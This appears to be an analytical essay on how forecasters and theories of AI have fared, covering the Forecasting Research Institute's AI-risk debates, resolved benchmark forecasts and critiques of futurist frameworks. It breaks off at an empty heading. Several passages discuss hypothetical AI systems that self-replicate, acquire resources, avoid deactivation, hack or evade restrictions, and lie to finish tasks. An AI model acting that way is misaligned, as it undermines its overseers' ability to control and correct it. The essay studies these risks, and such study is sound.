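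Arb scored the predictions of science-fiction writers, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, reviewed the results on his blog Cold Takes. He judged the futurists' record to be fine, with some impressive predictions and some embarrassing ones. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, but Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive. He admitted that "fine" has no clear standard and that others might disagree. A 50 percent success rate would be poor on easy questions but remarkable if each prediction had only a one in 20 chance of coming true.

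The blogger Dan Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas, such as Moore's law or quantum mechanics, to nearly every subject generally predicted badly. They tended to have a superficial knowledge of the subjects they discussed, rarely examined their past mistakes, and used a few successes to sell their next predictions. The more accurate people knew their subjects deeply and had often learned from earlier errors. Nuño Sempere quotes Luu's conclusions in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*.

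Luu found that the big ideas did little to improve predictions even when they were true. Someone who correctly expected computing to become a million times cheaper still had to work out what people would do with it. Predicting whether video calls would replace business travel, for example, required understanding why people travel. This fits Tetlock's later point that a person with a true theory can still be a poor forecaster.

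However, Luu's review can't show that big ideas cause bad predictions. The unsuccessful futurists he reviewed had a favourite idea and a shallow knowledge of their subjects, and either could explain their failures. The proliferation specialists combined general principles with detailed knowledge and did well. Futurists also become famous for bold and entertaining predictions, so the famous ones may be less accurate than other people who rely on broad theories. Tetlock's hedgehogs are more worrying for theorists, because their predictions were least accurate in their own areas of expertise.

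Karnofsky and Luu could both be partly right, because a group of futurists can do better than blind guessing even if its members who rely on one idea do badly. But a forecaster cannot work out from either review how much weight a theory of AI deserves, because few of the old predictions came with a probability, and it is impossible to tell from any of them what the same person would have predicted without the theory.

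### From short questions to AI

Forecasters who do well over three months may not do well over 30 years. Sempere, himself a successful forecaster, gives several reasons. People improve by making a prediction, seeing the result and adjusting, and nobody can do this many times with questions that take decades to resolve. Short questions may also teach the wrong habits. For example, forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. This helps with questions about the next few months but could mislead them about the next few decades. They may not remember where they picked up such an intuition, so they may not know when to drop it. Sempere also thinks that forecasters developed their skills in a period of relatively slow technological change.

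His best example is a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance each year. One forecaster says 2 percent every year and another says zero. The chance that the catastrophe won't happen in 25 years is 60 percent. If it doesn't, the second forecaster will have the better record, even though she is wrong about the risk.

The Brier score hardly corrects this even after the disaster. If it happens once in 50 years, a forecaster who said 2 percent every year has an average score of 0.0196, and one who said zero has 0.02. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such risks. The penalty for each question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Over the same 50 years, the total penalty would be 4.9 for a forecaster who said 2 percent, 7.0 for one who said 0.1 percent, and infinite for one who said zero. But before the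 disaster, people who ignored the risk also do better under the logarithmic score.

Forecasting questions about AI are hard to word precisely. A colleague of Sempere's knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Forecasters can either leave the definition loose and answer slightly different questions, or spend a lot of effort making it precise. Even simple quantities can be ambiguous. If a chip-maker invests a billion dollars in an AI company, which spends the money on the investor's chips, it isn't clear how much the company paid for its computing power.

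Some of the most important questions also resolve too late for a prize to reward accurate forecasts. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to collect a prize for predicting it. A forecaster asked whether AI will create enormous wealth has a reason to say no, because the prize would be worth little to her if everyone were rich. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a high estimate of risk leads people to make AI safer, the disaster may not happen, and the forecasters who warned about it would then look wrong.

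Forecasters with good records on short-term questions don't agree about AI either. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, his own forecasting group, expects AI to transform the world more than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did. Someone who trusts successful forecasters still has to choose between them, and their scores on short-term questions about politics won't settle that choice.

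Sempere still thinks that forecasting compares reasonably well with other ways people have tried to understand the future of AI, such as abstract books like *Superintelligence*, mathematical arguments and online debate. He warns against abandoning it for scenario planning, which might assume even more strongly that planners know what kind of future to expect, and might give them no way to notice that none of their theories is any good.

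## Experiments in which forecasters debated AI risk

Most forecasting tournaments give participants little reason to argue about theories of AI, since they can score well without explaining anything. The Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock among the researchers, ran two experiments in which people who disagreed about AI risk had to explain their views to one another. Karger, who worked on both, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that forecasts aren't the only way to approach such problems, but that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts they usually don't state.

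### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who studied threats to humanity at think tanks.

Earlier that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right. The organisers therefore rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise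 their own.

The table shows what the two groups thought AI would do by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Dividing the second row by the first gives roughly the probability that a catastrophe would cause extinction, though the two medians may come from different people. The results were similar for both groups, at 25 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. So the two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone.

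The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about the near future than about 2100. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that have resolved, so those results don't show which group to trust about 2100.

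*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had a reason to share their best arguments.

Several people blamed the quality of the debate. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that his teammates commented less and less as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had argued badly. After so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people considered recent progress hype, and he wasn't ready to answer them. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, were new to the arguments about extinction. He doubted that they could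 absorb those arguments in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

McCluskey's complaint about expertise isn't true of the whole sample, but he may well have met few AI researchers in his own discussions. If these critics are right, the tournament provides little evidence on whether theories of AI risk can persuade a sceptic who has studied them properly.

### A longer debate with fewer people

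In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix these problems with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) gives a shorter account in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

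The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The researchers expected everyone in this group to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the group's members.

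The debate lasted eight weeks. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. All participants argued on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

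The forecasters estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

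The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. The debate seems to have had little to do with even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned in a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The researchers couldn't measure how much the arguments contributed because they had no comparison group that followed the news but didn't debate.

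### Looking for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and nearly all the questions they chose to forecast would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers could then work out the risk if the answer was no, because a consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

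risk now = chance of yes × risk if yes + chance of no × risk if no.

An ideal crux is an event that two people think is unequally likely, though they agree on what it would imply about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both think the risk would be 90 percent if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and below 1 percent otherwise. Their estimates differ because Alice gives the transformation a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. By the end of 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will agree almost completely about the risk.

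The real participants had no crux like this. The best one they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A sceptic with the alias Blake gave this a 15 percent chance, and a concerned participant called Yael gave it 31.5 percent.

| | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
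|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| **Gap in percentage points** | **22.7** | **30.3** | **19.2** |

A "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a "no" would bring them slightly closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a 22 percent chance of "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On a logarithmic measure of disagreement, they put the reduction at about 5 percent. They also ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by how much this crux was expected to reduce their disagreement, and Blake and Yael were the middle pair. For 49 of those pairings, no other question was expected to reduce it more.

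The table compares answers to some of the other questions. Each figure is a median, so the figures in a row don't necessarily match any one person's answers. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk (if yes / if no) | Expected change in disagreement |
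|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% smaller |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complicated model car | 20% / 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% smaller |
| An AI writes and releases a better AI programmer without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.1% | 1.6% smaller |
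| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% larger |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 10.3% larger |

No single question comes close to explaining the disagreement. Several together might explain more, but the researchers didn't ask what people would think if two or three of these events happened.

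The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. One question was about two AI disasters within three years, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage and the second at least ten times as much. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent an hour, which was lower than the risk they had started with. The sceptics' median rose from about 0.3 percent to 1.3 percent with the extra time. Concerned participants had also said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because of policy news.

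### What would move the sceptics

The sceptics understood the theoretical case for danger but gave it little weight. They accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals and seek power, but saw no good reason to think this was much more likely than other outcomes. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Many also thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps, whereas the concerned group thought survival would, as Soares had argued in his review of Carlsmith's report.

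The sceptics did say they would react to a demonstration. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median from 25 percent to 2 percent but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. The sceptics were consistent in ignoring theory, whether it was reassuring or alarming.

Even a tenfold increase would only raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, far below what the concerned group already believed. The median sceptic also saw only a 1 percent chance that METR would find such abilities. For someone with these figures, about nine-tenths of the risk comes from futures in which nobody has found them by 2030, so she can't rely on a clear warning before then.

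Participants were asked how they would respond to four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing instrumental convergence. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast. A concerned participant said that such examples would be easy to produce, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. So a laboratory example of a predicted behaviour may do little to persuade sceptics, who mostly want to see AI systems that are dangerous outside the laboratory.

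### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about longer periods and less extreme harms. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 88 percent in the concerned group and 90 percent among the sceptics.

Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

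| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30 percent because each one is a separate median.)

The groups disagree about more than timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that people would still be needed for many important tasks, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely. The list of outcomes also includes harm from people misusing AI, which doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. The sceptics' median for a large fall in well-being through misuse by 2100 was 4 percent, compared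 with the concerned group's 2 percent. Two people can therefore give similar totals while worrying about different disasters. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

The gap also remained when the question allowed for some survivors. The researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

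The two groups may be closer on what to do about the danger. One sceptic said that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. Another commented on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the sceptics broadly agreed that even a 0.1 to 1 percent risk was frighteningly high.

### Why so few people changed their minds

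The sceptics may have been right not to change their estimates. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, its supporters should take this as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that safety researchers have a motive to believe the argument for AI risk, because it would make their work some of the most important in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 percent.

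This is a reasonable argument for lowering a very high estimate, but it applies to both sides. The sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group, and several members of that group also had strong public records on short-term questions. Distrust of theory also doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1 percent. A sceptic with that estimate can give at most a 0.4 percent chance that the concerned group is right that the risk is 25 percent, which is very confident for someone who thinks the distant future is hard to predict.

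Another reader suggested that the concerned group may have no general preference for theory. People who expect an unprecedented catastrophe need a theory to explain why the future will differ from the past, while those who expect none can point to the historical record. A third reader asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The experiment covered only AI, so its results don't show whether they do.

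The second experiment makes Alexander's explanation, that the sceptics hadn't properly engaged with the theory, less convincing. The sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group did, and in a survey at the end, both groups listed most of the other side's main arguments correctly. But a reader noticed an important omission. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out the first claim on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone who misses that claim may understand each part of the case and still not see why the concerned group treats disaster as the default. Still, it is hard to believe that this one omission accounts for a 167-fold difference.

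How the researchers chose participants probably matters more. They picked people from opposite ends of the debate and left out everyone in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. The sceptics had also taken part in the persuasion tournament, so the researchers partly selected people who had already heard months of argument without becoming very worried. The concerned participants were the more unusual group. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the probability of extinction at 0.38 percent, which would have met the sceptics' threshold. The median AI expert put it at 3 percent, well below the 10 percent that the researchers expected from concerned participants. A debate between typical superforecasters and typical AI experts would have started with a much smaller gap.

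However, selection can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament included a wider range of people and they didn't persuade one another either. Selecting people with extreme views can also make groups appear to converge, because some people give an extreme answer partly by chance and tend to give a more moderate one when asked again.

Trust may be the most useful explanation. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 1 percent if the typical superforecaster's rose to at least 5 percent, and 0.02 percent if it didn't. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their estimates at all if prominent safety researchers, including Ngo and Shah, became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected the people they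 trust to change their minds only for a good reason, and doubt that participants meant simply to copy their peers. If so, an argument that persuades one respected superforecaster may influence sceptics more than the same argument from a safety researcher.

Neither experiment can show which group is right about 2100. In both, people kept their estimates after hearing the opposing case. This would happen whether the concerned group was stubbornly holding to a wrong theory or the sceptics were stubbornly rejecting a correct one.

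### Have events settled any of the cruxes?

The METR question appears to be still open. It can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030, and it can resolve "yes" only if METR or a similar group concludes that AI has all three abilities. METR's time horizons can't settle it, however long they become, because they measure how much work a system can complete, not whether it could survive an attempt to shut it down. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers would be alarming, but it would not be enough on its own for a "yes".

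People may also disagree about whether the conditions have been met. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked how hard the system would have to be to deactivate. It might be enough for an AI's remaining copies to start new ones when somebody switches one off, or the AI might have to break into secure private computing clusters and run across them. The reader thought the second would be far harder than the other conditions, since the largest models need specialised hardware and a human team would need several engineers to do it.

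Neither group would treat most AI news as evidence. The median forecaster in each group said they wouldn't change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year, if AI systems wrote several of the most popular phone apps, or if the US government required developers to test their systems before release.

Another question about dangerous behaviour could resolve "yes" much more easily, after a single serious incident. It asks whether a developer will try to disable its own AI, built at a cost of at least $10 million, after the AI seeks power on its own initiative in at least one of several ways, such as hacking or getting round attempts to restrict it. The concerned group gave this a 30 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 5 percent. Even after a clear "yes", the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would still be only 0.2 percent.

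## How forecasts and theories of AI have fared so far

The questions that divided the two sides in those debates are mostly still open, but 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened. Three of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

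| Actual result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, one could multiply the ratios:

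2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the results were independent, someone who began by thinking either group equally likely to understand AI progress better would now be 98 percent sure it was the experts. But the results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as a single event with a typical likelihood ratio of a little under 3, that person should be only about 74 percent sure.

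Across all the resolved questions, the experts had no such lead. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be chance. The experts' forecasts about climate technology help to explain why. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Experts seem to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on carbon capture.

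Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

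One of the questions that resolve in 2030, whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, should be more informative. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### The expert panel and an open contest

The same institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel has continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 it forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached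 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so luck may explain part of what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a long-run success rate of 20 percent on such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six.

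In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

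The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this subject. Their median date for an eight-hour task at 80 percent success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Both dates are late compared with METR's trend. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or five to six months if the horizon doubles every four months and nine to ten if it doubles every seven. Forecasters who chose 2030 must have either expected the trend to slow sharply or not worked out what it implied.

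An open contest better shows how AI specialists do when they compete. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. About three-quarters of them said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

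| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
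| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of test scores, and far better than the tournament's, though they looked only one year ahead. The forecasters' ranges were reasonable too. Forecasters could add an interval that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer, and on average across the seven questions, about 77 percent of these intervals contained it. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58 percent.

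They also underestimated some dangers, despite being so worried about them. OpenAI used to rate its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to high, and it did. Many had reasoned that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and they wrongly expected models to fail at this too.

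### Theory, knowledge or trends

AI specialists may have done better than superforecasters because they had a good theory, knew more about the systems, or were more willing to extend a trend. The contest offers some evidence on each explanation.

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the five test-score questions, though a gap of that size would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time if the groups were equally good. The comparison therefore does not show that a theory of rapid progress helped. Ajeya Cotra finished third, even though her Biological Anchors model gave a date that now looks decades too late, so a person can do poorly with one framework and still be excellent at predicting next year's results.

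The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three of the project's staff out of 413 people. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern. Vollmer's weakest forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were for RE-Bench. In each case they expected faster progress at coding or AI research, as their theory that AI will speed up its own development would predict. The RE-Bench result is somewhat uncertain because nobody had evaluated two of the strongest models on it. Staff also chose whether to publish their names, and those with bad scores had less reason to.

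Recent technical news made forecasts more accurate. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to about 24 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, while the median forecast made afterwards was about 10 percent too high. Forecasters could learn about o3's score from the news, without any theory of intelligence.

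Trend-following explains much of the rest. Among people who explained their Cybench forecasts, a common mistake was to argue that the test looked hard instead of extending its past scores. Others thought companies would hide good results to avoid scrutiny, which was plausible but made their forecasts worse. But trend-following failed to predict revenue, which grew nearly fivefold. Many forecasters assumed it would double or triple, and even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

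So the specialists' advantage probably came mostly from following the field and taking its trends seriously. The contest results don't rule out that theory also helped, because most entrants belonged to the same school of thought and hardly anyone who sees AI as a normal technology seems to have taken part. A theory might also have helped earlier by persuading people that AI was worth following closely, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of people who already follow it.

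### How much the superforecasters' views should count

Larsen has argued that superforecasters' views on AI and its risks should hardly change anyone's mind. He sees a few good reasons to defer to someone. One is a record of success in exactly the subject in question, and another is membership in a profession that strongly selects for being right about it, as mathematics does. It also makes sense to defer to someone who keeps producing arguments that turn out to be correct, or who is both honest and much more intelligent than the person deferring.

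Larsen thinks superforecasters fail all of these tests when the subject is AI. They have repeatedly underestimated its progress, and organisers selected them for skill at other kinds of question. Those he has talked to seemed reasonable but didn't know much about AI, and mostly argued that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He thinks this is the wrong base rate because AI is more like a new species than a new technology. He would also prefer people to reason for themselves, since a community in which everyone defers has fewer new ideas and is prone to groupthink.

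Others with forecasting experience agreed. A former employee of the forecasting site Metaculus said that when he asked professional forecasters about AI risk, he often found almost no awareness of the arguments and no interest in them. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute has also said he is underwhelmed by how typical experts and superforecasters have done on AI capabilities. Because his criticism covers both groups, it doesn't support simply replacing one with the other.

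Larsen's evidence from contests is weaker. He said the top entrants he recognised all seemed to be specialists in AI risk, but admitted that this was a biased way to count and that he didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered. Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI describes as a regular top forecaster, finished two places above Larsen.

One commenter replied that forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't validate a whole worldview. Estimating the risk from AI requires judgements about regulation, how quickly firms adopt the technology and what the systems can do, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. Someone who can predict how fast test scores rise may know very little about how governments respond to an accident. The commenter thought that accurate revenue forecasts would be better evidence than accurate forecasts of test scores, and the specialists' revenue forecasts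 were wrong by a factor of nearly two. He accepted that superforecasters' poor results should shift some weight to people such as Larsen, but wanted somebody to work out how much.

In the tournament, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. Averaging the two gives a rough starting estimate of 1.7 percent. A forecaster who fully accepts Larsen's argument and ignores the superforecasters would move to 3 percent. That is nearly double, but far below the 20 percent that the concerned group gave for existential catastrophe at the end of the later debate. To reach 20 percent, she would need a reason to trust that group over AI experts in general, and the resolved questions don't provide one.

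The commenter also warned that people often notice that nobody is a proven expert and then put most of the weight on their own view. A lack of feedback on a subject weakens everyone's claim to have judged it well. Larsen's argument is therefore a much stronger case against deferring to superforecasters about next year's AI systems than for any particular probability of catastrophe.

### Sempere's verdicts, two years later

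Scored questions test people more directly than they test theories. Sempere's *Memo on the grain of truth problem* judged the theories themselves, and concluded in 2024 that frameworks about AI had failed one after another. He began with Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which argued that rapid change would overwhelm people. Sempere objected that people had adapted better than Toffler expected, for example by continually raising the standard for what counts as AGI. Some of his verdicts on more recent frameworks have held up better than others.

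He argued against Kurzweil that progress had been continuous, with no singularity and no nanotechnology. The points about continuity and the singularity are unfair, because *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity in 2045 and Kurzweil's theory predicts a smooth curve until then. Nanotechnology is a better test, because Kurzweil expected it to mature in the 2020s and there is little sign that it will. His claims about hardware are a better test still. In 2001 he thought that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doublings would come faster. Even a steady yearly doubling would have multiplied it about 33 million times by 2026. Processors have become enormously cheaper, but not by nearly that much. This failure doesn't refute the general claim that technology accelerates, because that claim gives no rate.

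Sempere's verdict on Hanson still looks right. Language models have become useful for many kinds of work, while nobody has copied a human brain into software. But *The Age of Em* is mostly about what would happen if brain emulations came first. Since that hasn't happened, its forecasts about wages and growth are less relevant, but events haven't shown that Hanson's economics was wrong.

Drexler expected many specialised services, and Sempere objected that language models turned out to be generalists. The underlying models still are. Outsiders generally think that several successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, are continuations of one base model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). However, companies sell separate products for writing software and for doing research. A defender of Drexler could call these services, but then his framework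 would fit almost any AI industry. The falsifiable version is that no single system will need broad abilities or long-term goals, and the part about broad abilities has already failed.

The verdict on Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute needs the most revision. Sempere wrote that AI was so far a tool and not an agent, much more like Google Maps than James Bond. By 2026 this was no longer a good description. Developers sell systems that take an instruction, plan the work, operate a computer and make large changes to software with little supervision. During 2025, OpenAI raised its risk rating for its models' autonomy from low to medium. METR's measurements imply that the best systems can finish some software projects that would take a skilled person many hours.

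Bostrom's argument also requires an agent to pursue one final goal in everything it does. Today's agents mostly pursue whatever goal a user or developer gives them, and then get another. If an agent lies, breaks into another system or evades a restriction to finish a task, that supports instrumental convergence, because even a temporary goal can give a system reasons to seek access and resources. But it doesn't show that the system has a lasting goal of its own. So Sempere was too quick to dismiss the idea that AI systems would be agents, but his doubt that they would be "single-minded" is still reasonable.

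Much of Bostrom's framework has not yet been tested, because it concerns machines far more capable than people. Some of it is also hard to test. Bostrom argues that a dangerous system may behave well while it is weak, so both good and bad behaviour are compatible with his theory. But the two are not equally likely if the theory is true, so a supporter could make a testable prediction by stating in advance precisely how often agents should try to avoid shutdown in ordinary use.

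### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Olympiad

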